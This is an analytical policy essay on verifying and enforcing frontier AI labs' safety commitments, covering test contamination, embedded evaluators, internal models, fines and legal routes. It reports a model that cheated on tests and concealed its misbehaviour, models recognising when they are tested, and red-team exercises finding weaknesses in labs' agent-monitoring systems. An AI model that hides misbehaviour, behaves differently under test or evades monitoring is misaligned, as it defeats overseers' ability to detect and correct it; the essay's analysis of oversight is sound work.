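If a lab has trained its model on a known test, re-testing with the same questions will only reproduce the inflated score. Amin Karbasi of Cisco, a technology company, told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. A regulator can avoid this problem by using new questions of the same kind and difficulty that the developer has not seen. If the model scores much worse on these than the developer reported, the regulator has good reason to doubt the developer's figure.

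The developer's ordinary online service is unsuitable for secret tests because the company can record every prompt. METR had a version of Sol without safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning, but it accessed both through a connection run by OpenAI.

New tests can be very expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which a model must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it. A test with 20 flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, and it would lose much of its value once the flaws became public. One AI company responded that its model could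 look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but it would test a dangerous ability on other people's computers.

Even with enough money, evaluators need the company's permission to test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that he blames the short deadlines and limited access on evaluators' dependence on the company's goodwill. A legal right to test, like the one the EU has, would remove that dependence.

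### Products that recognise a test

Hidden questions do not help if the model can detect that it is being tested. Rost treats this as a different kind of secrecy from trade secrets. A court can order a company to disclose a trade secret, but disclosure is a poor remedy when the model changes its behaviour because someone is checking. He offers this as a hypothesis from six case studies that he rated alone.

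AI models' ability to recognise tests is well documented, although how often they do so depends on the model and the test. METR observed that Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence that it will behave well in general use, though this does not prove that it would behave worse.

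Sol cheated openly and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that people caught this, because it suggests they would catch worse behaviour too. METR also argues, convincingly, that it might worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved. The developer might have fixed the problem, or the model might have learned to hide it, and a test before release could not show which. METR says that finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

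Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that passed its official test and failed outside it. US law limited how much nitrogen oxide a diesel car could emit, and regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, Volkswagen sold about 482,000 diesel cars in the US with software that could recognise the test. The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test, the car used its full pollution controls. On the road, it reduced them and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

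The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions in ordinary driving. The council expected the American models to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The engineers put portable measuring equipment in three cars, drove them around California, and took one to Seattle and back. Their 2014 report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

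The road tests revealed a problem but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update that made little difference. California's regulators then ran their own variations on the laboratory test. In September 2015, about 16 months after the engineers published their results, Volkswagen admitted what it had done. It did so after federal and Californian regulators made clear that they would not approve its diesels for the next year without an explanation.

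In the sampling formula, *s* was zero for repeats of the official test on a Volkswagen, so a thousand re-tests would have found nothing. On the road, *s* was close to one, and *p* was one because every affected car ran the software, so testing a single car was enough to find the problem. A regulator can learn more from changing the test conditions once than from repeating the same test many times.

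Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised emissions tests, so someone at the company knew about it. An AI model might learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Its developer could then sincerely promise that the model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, and no whistleblower would know there was anything to report.

The nearest equivalent of a road test is to examine what a model does in real use. This is harder than measuring exhaust, because a car pollutes on every journey while a model may do something dangerous once in a million conversations. Those conversations also belong to customers, and even the evaluators Anthropic gives the most access cannot see customer data. A regulator could ask the developer to search the conversations with an agreed tool and return only the totals, but the regulator would then be relying on the developer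 again. Records of how the developer's own staff use the model are easier to share, and they also cover versions that are never released to the public.

### Observing from inside the company

An observer inside the company can check what the developer does as well as what its model can do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on procedures, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo also says that testing the final version could not have caught the July Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo would gain work if companies accepted this argument, but the attack supports it.

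Evaluators with inside access have already found faults that no safety report would have revealed. METR lists two exercises from 2026 in which outsiders attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their AI agents. One METR researcher spent three weeks on Anthropic's system. Later, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, also a non-profit, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. The researchers found new weaknesses in both systems. Either company could have truthfully reported that it monitored its agents without readers learning how easily an agent could evade the monitoring.

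Anthropic has gone furthest in letting observers in. In October 2026 it gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal systems, roughly matching what its own risk-assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The only things off limits are customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the regulator, and the bank does not choose them.

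Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove certain kinds of confidential information. The first major result under these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be valuable.

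Direct reporting to the regulator, as in the federal bill, would avoid most of this problem if the reports were unredacted, because a regulator is not a competitor. The regulator would need secure computers and strict rules for staff who later take jobs in the industry.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will get some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developer's control during training and internal use.

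Transluce's project comes closest to what a regulator would want, because it examines the developer's own tests. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Such a review could expose a problem that the weaker checks do not reliably catch, where a test runs correctly and gives the same score every time but does not measure what the company says it measures.

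Critics say that OpenAI has kept too much control over what its assessors see. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the access over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's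 promise.

The restriction on conversations may be the most damaging. An observer can learn from documents what was supposed to happen, but employees know if somebody skipped a test or left a result unrecorded. An engineer is unlikely to mention this if the company is told about the conversation in advance. A law could give observers the right to speak to any employee in private.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the US government to secure this kind of access but leave the observing to outside organisations. Like Brundage and colleagues, he thinks the government lacks the expertise. He adds that its agencies are still fighting over who will control AI policy, and that stationing officials permanently in private companies would be too intrusive. He thinks employees would talk more openly to evaluators they already know. He concedes that evaluators may become too close to the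 companies, and suggests rotating them and having the government oversee them.

But a regulator that followed this advice would be delegating the checking as well as the testing. It would have to judge whether an evaluator had checked thoroughly enough without having seen the evidence firsthand. Leicht is probably right that overseeing evaluators is still a bit easier than overseeing the training of a frontier model, but the regulator would still need a few people who could read the logs and occasionally join the evaluators inside the lab.

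### Models that never leave the company

All five checks assume that the regulator knows which model to check. Customers, researchers and journalists draw attention to a model once it is on sale, but a company can use a more capable one internally for months without any of them noticing. Leicht points out that about a week after the public first got access to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed such a model, which it was using on famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

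Internal models can also be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run them with fewer safeguards and give them more freedom. Some versions comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental software or start training another model. Its developer may also keep adjusting it, so by March it may be rather different from the model tested in January.

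Kwon and Casper studied how four sets of rules from 2025 treat such models: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. All four leave gaps, though the two state laws are the most explicit. They require large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and send the state confidential summaries every quarter, but they don't require the test data behind the summaries or create a way to verify them. In practice, the state can carry out only the weakest of the five checks, and only on an abridged report. Developers must also review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.

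Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has to write a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers most internal models, because companies usually build them into larger systems, which the Act treats as placing them on the market. Nobody has tested this reading yet.

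The proposed federal law would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is enough for every check except observing on site. But they could demand these only from a company that the law covers, and coverage depends on facts that the company holds, such as how much computing power its training used. The regulator would therefore have to establish that the law covers a company before it could demand the information needed to establish this. The bill's ban on unsafe deployment would not help, because it applies only when a model leaves the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a developer could break the law for years without detection, unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

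This circle is a weakness in how legislators write the rules, and they can fix part of it. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the US Supreme Court let an agency demand a company's records to find out whether a labour law covered the company, without first proving that the law did. An AI law could explicitly include the same power. The problem is smaller for the best-known labs, since nobody doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models. It is more serious for a company that has never released one and that the regulator has no reason to suspect.

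A regulator has the power to question a lab it knows about, but may not know what to ask. New York's registration rule helps only a little. Large developers must identify themselves to the state and renew the filing every two years, but they do not have to list their internal models or describe what those models can do. Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong. California protects some employees who report dangers, but this works only if they recognise a danger and are willing to risk their careers.

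A better rule would require developers to notify the regulator of every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, before anyone outside the testing team uses it and again after any major change to its training or tools. The notice could be one confidential page giving the model's digital fingerprint, its uses and the tests it has undergone. A lab could still fail to report a model, but an on-site observer or a log entry for the unreported model could expose the omission.

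## Enforcing a commitment that has been broken

A developer may break a commitment even when it expects the regulator to find out, if the penalty is small compared with the gain. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime this way in 1968, and the same condition applies to a safety promise. A breach does not pay if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator both detects the breach and penalises it, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is the developer's gain.

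### When a breach pays

Suppose a lab with a yearly turnover of $40 billion has promised to finish its hacking tests before it releases a model. It skips some of them, releases the model early and gains $200 million, which is what it would gain if the model raised its revenue by 6% for one month. If the law allows a fine of 3% of turnover, the lab risks losing $1.2 billion. Breaking the promise then loses the lab money on average if the chance of a full fine is higher than 200 ÷ 1,200, or about 17%.

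Suppose a lab gains $200 million by breaking a commitment. If the law caps the fine at $1 million, the lab comes out $199 million ahead even when the fine is certain, so better checking cannot make up for a cap that low.

Even 17% may be hard to reach, because the regulator has to find the breach, prove it and then impose the maximum fine. In the earlier example, five random re-tests had a 23% chance of finding an error. A regulator that relied on them would have to impose the full fine after almost three in four discoveries, and regulators often settle for less. A fine of 0.5% of turnover would only cancel the gain, so the lab would lose nothing by breaking its commitment. The gain could also be larger, and would equal the maximum fine if the new model raised revenue by 12% for three months.

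A court might also make the lab hand over what it gained. The lab then keeps *G* only if it escapes punishment, so the breach does not pay if

*p* > *G* / (*F* + *G*)

Confiscating the gain as well as imposing a $1.2 billion fine lowers the break-even probability from 17% to 14%. If the fine is only $1 million, the break-even probability is 99.5% even with confiscation. Confiscation does little to make a small fine a stronger deterrent, because the lab still risks losing little more than it gained.

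The condition leaves out costs that the regulator does not impose, such as lost customers and private lawsuits, which may worry a lab more than the fine. It also assumes the lab knows it is breaking its promise. The German banks that underestimated their risks may not have realized they were doing anything wrong. Fines can reduce unintentional mistakes only by making staff check their work more carefully.

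### The legal routes in December 2026

| Route | What a developer can be penalised for | Who can investigate | Highest penalty | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Failing to assess and reduce serious risks, withholding information, or refusing access to a model | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No publicly known fine |
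| California's SB 53 | Breaking its own published safety framework, making false statements, or failing to report an incident | The attorney general | $1 million per violation | No publicly known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None, because it starts on 1 January 2027 |
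| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus failing to have a yearly audit | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None, because it starts on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Nothing directly | Nobody named | None | None |

### Fines and access in the European Union

Of these routes, only the EU's allows a single fine large enough to deter the breach in the example. The AI Act requires companies to test their most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A Code of Practice describes one way to comply. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a company that chooses not to sign the Code must still comply with the Act.

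According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter, but Meta has not. A company that does not sign has to show that it complies in some other way, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

Signatories decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but CSET notes that they must define this limit in advance. The Commission should therefore find it easier to act against a lab that exceeded its own limit than against one that set the limit too high.

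The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the detailed rules, which came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Officials can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, including source code, model weights and the computers that run the model. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would record their tests, which would help keep the test questions secret. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it has to consider any contracts those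 experts had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but does not choose one.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, and Article 92 of the Act requires each access request to mention those fines. The maximum fine is 3%, the same as for a safety breach, so the Commission can threaten a large penalty without proving what the developer was hiding.

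The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) asked for the rules to say explicitly that this power covers models already on sale, and to let the Commission use it after a formal case has begun. The final rules do neither, but this may matter little in practice because the Act separately allows the Commission to have a model withdrawn or recalled.

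Uuk also pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft set the grounds or the maximum for periodic penalties, which build up while a breach continues. The final rules mention these penalties but still set neither the grounds nor the maximum. This omission matters if a lab would rather pay a single fine than end the breach.

Even a strong case could take years. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, but each formal step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. It imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, a similar law for online platforms, in December 2025. The social network X was fined €120 million, two years after the Commission opened the case. An AI developer could replace its flagship model several times in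 two years.

### Small fines in the American states

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has legally required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Kodama and Chen quote the penalty clause, which allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Members of the public cannot sue over a breach of the framework, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

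A court would have to find 200 separate violations and impose the maximum penalty for each to cancel a gain of $200 million. The penalty clause leaves open whether each skipped test, each model or each day counts as a separate violation, so the attorney general could argue for the higher count. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

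California has no routine way to find out whether labs follow their frameworks. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have required outside audits. SB 53 left them out, though its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, has predicted that they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

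SB 53's $1 million cap on penalties matters even if, as a defender could say, punishment is not the law's main purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to collect evidence about AI risks for later policies. It says California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. The cap also applies to a lab that conceals an incident, so the state has little leverage to obtain the evidence it wants.

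Employees may be a better source. SB 53 protects staff who work on risk if they report a serious danger to the public. Kodama and Chen point out that an older labour law protects any employee in California who reports a suspected breach of a statute. Because SB 53 makes the framework binding, an engineer who saw colleagues skip a promised test could tell the attorney general under the older law without having to show that anyone was in danger.

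The attorney general is seeking court orders and surrender of profits from OpenAI, but SB 53's penalty clause provides for neither. Private plaintiffs also have to use other laws. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action over the Hugging Face attack relies on California's computer-fraud law.

New York's RAISE Act would originally have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the trade association CCIA. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office announced lower caps of $1 million and $3 million. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) records both the reduction and a delay in enforcement until January 2027. Even the original caps were far below the gain in the example. New York's main advantage over California is that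 developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

Illinois has the same caps, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A court would have to find 68 violations before the fines could exceed $200 million. But Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Every year an outside auditor will check whether each large developer followed its own framework. The law firm Akerman says neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify this. According to the software vendor Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the attorney general will receive a summary and a redacted report.

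The audits begin in January 2028. The duty to have a framework also begins then, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so Illinois will have little basis for punishing a developer that breaks its framework in 2027.

The federal government could weaken all three state laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* warns that the government may challenge or override some of these laws. Developers have less reason to fear a penalty if they expect a court to strike down the law that imposes it.

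### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page safety agreement. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which quotes most of the text. The White House called it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

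Each company agreed to four layers of control. The company itself will monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that the controls work and that any problems get fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from all of them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

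An outsider could check whether a company has an auditor and a board committee. But the text does not define the "robust" controls it calls for. It also sets no deadline, test or threshold, so a company could claim to have kept most of its promises whatever its models did.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that could most plausibly treat a broken promise as an offence.

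### Turning a voluntary promise into a legal case

A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable when a company makes it publicly. The FTC enforces the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that largely supports the accord, says that publishing the commitments could let the FTC punish labs that break them.

In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC set out what it must show to prove deception. The company must have made a claim, left something out or acted in a way that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers. The claim, omission or conduct must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

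If a lab told its customers that an outside auditor had assessed its controls when none had, the FTC would have a simple case. The case would be harder if an auditor had assessed the controls but the lab's model still broke into another company's computers. The FTC would have to show that reasonable customers took the lab's promise of "robust internal controls" as a factual claim rather than ordinary boasting, and that the controls fell short of that claim, which a single failure might not prove.

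The lab could also argue that the promise was not material, because few people choose a chatbot for its biosecurity checks. But the accord states that the four layers are meant to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which would help the FTC show that the companies expected customers to care about the layers. Businesses that connect a model to their own systems also have an obvious reason to care whether it hacks computers.

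Since the 1990s, the FTC has used this approach against companies that broke privacy promises. The Facebook case shows how slowly the approach can work. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. It paid no fine but accepted an order to change its practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

A first breach usually leads to an order like Facebook's rather than a fine. The Supreme Court weakened the FTC's position in 2021 by ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its usual route to court to recover money from companies. For a lab considering breaking a promise for the first time, *F* may therefore be little more than legal costs and bad publicity.

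Once a company is under an order, the FTC can seek about $53,000 for each violation, at the 2025 rate, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately. A single breach lasting a year would cost about $19 million. The agency would need to count many violations at once to reach a sum that matters to a large lab.

An order may still be more useful to a regulator than the first fine would have been. FTC orders often last 20 years and require regular outside assessments. An order could replace "robust internal controls" with specific tests, records and deadlines, which the FTC could then enforce.

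An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, though few details are public. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, so it cannot have started as an attempt to enforce the accord.

The Cato Institute worries that the accord gives the executive too much freedom to punish labs. The accord does not specify which sanctions the government may use or whether a good audit would protect a company from them. Cato cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. Undefined penalties are also poor deterrents, because a lab cannot weigh a penalty it cannot predict. The lab may come to believe that staying on good terms with the White House matters more than passing safety tests.

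### Whether the threat is credible

A large penalty deters a lab only if the lab thinks the regulator will impose it. The lab has reason to doubt this if the regulator needs the lab's help to prove that it broke its commitment.

A lab that breaks its framework in California could be fined up to $1 million if it discloses the evidence. If it conceals a reportable incident and the state finds out, it risks perhaps one more fine of the same size. The lab can therefore expect to pay less by hiding the evidence, unless discovery is very likely. The EU reduces this incentive because it can impose its largest fine for concealment alone. Another solution is for the commitment to state that a lab that cannot produce the records of a test counts as having failed that test.

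The regulator may also depend on labs in other ways. Uuk warns that regulators compromise their independence when they rely on the same few companies for data, computing power and technical expertise. A regulator might prefer a quiet settlement to a fine if it will soon need the lab's engineers to explain a new model.

The government may depend on the lab's services, so banning a model that its own staff use every day would disrupt its work. In 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

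A government may fine a company but avoid a penalty that could close it, for fear of the wider damage. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through it. Some US prosecutors wanted to bring criminal charges, but senior Justice Department officials overruled them because they feared the effect on the financial system, according to a 2016 report by Republican staff in the House of Representatives. HSBC paid $1.9 billion and stayed in business.

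AI labs are not yet in HSBC's position, because several companies sell similar models and a government can do without one of them, at least for a while. The US government showed that it was willing to stop a product when it suspended a released model in 2026. To keep that threat credible, a government should avoid relying on one lab for essential work and give enforcement to an agency that is not one of the lab's large customers.

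The EU has a further difficulty because most of the labs it regulates are American. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, Trump threatened trade retaliation. The Commission still fined X three months later. This suggests political pressure has not stopped European enforcement, though it may have affected the size or timing of the fines.

### Starting small and escalating

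A regulator whose only penalty is severe may never use it. No official would ban a model because a report arrived two days late, so labs would learn that they could ignore deadlines. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose a pyramid of sanctions that starts with persuasion and rises through warnings, civil fines and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking a licence. The regulator begins at the bottom, moves up if the company does not cooperate, and comes back down if it does.

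Ayres and Braithwaite argue that companies cooperate more willingly with a polite regulator if they know it can eventually close them down. Regulators with severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid can therefore do most of their work at the bottom, by persuasion.

The EU has most of the steps in such a pyramid. The Commission can ask for information, hold a formal discussion with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. If those steps fail, it can impose a fine or have the model withdrawn. Under SB 53, California can do little more than impose a small fine, so it has no stronger penalty to use if a lab pays and carries on as before. The federal FRONTIER Act would add a power to suspend work on a model.

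Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. SB 53 is similar but does not require a regulator to approve a lab's framework. A demanding framework exposes a lab to more legal risk than a vague one, which gives labs a reason to promise less.

The pyramid works best when a company deals with the regulator often and its early breaches do little damage. Neither condition is certain in AI, because a lab may release only a few major models a year and its first serious breach could be a catastrophe. Starting at the bottom of the pyramid also lets a lab commit its first offence with little penalty. If skipping a test is worth $200 million to the lab and the first response is a warning, the lab has a financial incentive to skip the test once.

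A regulator's first response to a broken commitment should depend on what the lab stood to gain and how much harm it risked. A warning is enough for a late report. If a log is missing, the regulator could void the result and make the lab pay for a new test. If a lab releases a model without a required test, the regulator should fine the lab more than it gained and suspend the release until someone has done the test. A lab that falsifies results should also lose the right to test its own models, but the regulator can credibly threaten this only if another competent tester is available.

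### How government threats affect self-regulators

The companies that signed the accord plan to develop their own standards together and may eventually create an industry body to enforce them. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005), Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty modelled how strict such a body would be. They had in mind financial bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange, which policed its own members.

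In one model, customers hire agents who may cheat them, for example by under-reporting what an investment earned. An industry body, whose members are the agents, decides how often to investigate them and how to punish cheats. The agents then compete for customers by offering contracts. Because the body serves its members, it investigates less often than customers would like. Customers know this, so they leave the agents a larger share of the profits to give them enough reason to be honest. Lax enforcement therefore makes the agents richer even though they compete with one another.

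When the government can also investigate, the industry body becomes stricter, but only by enough to keep the government out. Suppose, for illustration, that the government would step in if the body investigated fewer than 30% of its members each year. The body would then investigate only 30%. If budget cuts meant that the government would step in only below 10%, the body could cut its own investigations to 10%. A government can therefore influence a self-regulator without ever bringing a case, so an agency's lack of cases does not prove that it is useless.

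American nuclear power offers some support for the idea. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members' plants. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. The institute had seen the problem first, but the owner took its criticism much more seriously after the regulator had acted.

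An AI industry body would probably be weaker. In the model, lax enforcement hurts customers, who can at least adjust the terms of their contracts, but many of the people a dangerous AI system could harm have no contract with the lab. Nuclear companies also knew that one accident could turn the public against all of them, while an AI lab might hope that a rival's accident would win it customers.

The threat from Washington is also weak, since Trump prefers self-policing and opposes new federal legislation. The signatories may take more notice of the EU, which can fine them and test their models without their consent. But any government pressuring an industry body has to be able to tell when the body is being lax. If the labs and their auditors run all the tests, the industry can relax its standards without the government noticing.

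## Keeping enough testing capacity in the regulator

A regulator needs its own testers to notice when a lab or an industry body has become careless, but it tends to lose them once it leaves the testing to others.

Each time a lab tests a new model, its staff learn which tasks the model can cheat on, fix the test harness and add to their store of old results, while the regulator only receives a report. Because the regulator has few tests to run, it has little reason to replace a tester who leaves, and the vacant post is easy to cut from the budget. The remaining testers spend their days reading reports, and the best of them may move to jobs where they can still test. After a few rounds, the lab does the work better and more cheaply than the regulator could, which becomes an argument for delegating more.

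The lab may not pass on what it learns. Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' research on climate change and the information that financial auditors withheld in the Enron scandal. Anton Leicht, who now wants outside organisations to do the observing inside labs, warned in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that private oversight would "further atrophy state capacity". He argued that officials would have less reason to stay in touch with experts, and he would accept private oversight only if governments expanded their own capacity at the same time.

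The economist Oliver Williamson explained why whoever does the work becomes hard to replace. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he called an investment specific to a relationship if it would lose much of its value in any other use. Several firms may compete for a contract at first, but the winner then trains staff and builds equipment for that one customer, and its rivals can no longer match it when the contract comes up for renewal. Williamson had earlier studied Oakland, California, which awarded a cable television franchise to the company that offered the lowest price. The company fell behind schedule and asked for easier terms. The city granted many of them, partly because replacing the company would have been slow and expensive.

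A lab's test harness is specific in this sense, because its engineers built it around the lab's own models and software. Unlike in Oakland, nobody competed to do the testing, because only the lab had the model. Williamson's account fits outside testers more closely. A regulator might choose among several testers for a lab's first audit, but by the third audit only one of them knows the lab's systems.

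Oakland could have owned the cables and hired a company to run them. Similarly, a regulator could own the test tasks, the harness and the logs, and let different testers use them. It cannot own what the testers know, so it also has to keep some testers on staff.

### A test unit that stops hiring

Suppose a regulator has 100 testers, loses 15% of them a year and hires nobody for four years. It then has 100 × 0.85⁴, or about 52. After that it hires 20 people a year while 15% still leave:

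staff next year = 0.85 × staff this year + 20

Over successive years the unit grows to 64, 75, 84, 91, 97 and then 103 testers, so it needs six years to undo a four-year freeze. Growth slows because a larger unit loses more people. At 100 testers, 15 leave each year, so hiring 20 adds only five. The unit could never grow beyond about 133 testers (20 ÷ 0.15), because at that size as many people would leave each year as join.

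| Change to the example | Years of hiring needed to pass 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| The freeze lasts two years | 4 |
| The freeze lasts eight years | 8 |
| The regulator starts with no testers | 9 |
| It hires 30 a year | 3 |
| It hires 15 a year | It never does |
| 10% leave each year once hiring resumes | 4 |
| 20% leave each year once hiring resumes | It never does |

The balance between hiring and losses matters most. Doubling the length of the freeze adds only two years, but if the unit hires 15 people a year instead of 20, it never passes its old size.

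The headcount also overstates the recovery. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only about 20 of the 103 testers would have worked there before the freeze. If a recruit needs a year of practice to be useful, the unit would take twelve years instead of six to have 100 useful testers. The reality could be worse than these estimates, since labs will try hardest to hire the most experienced people.

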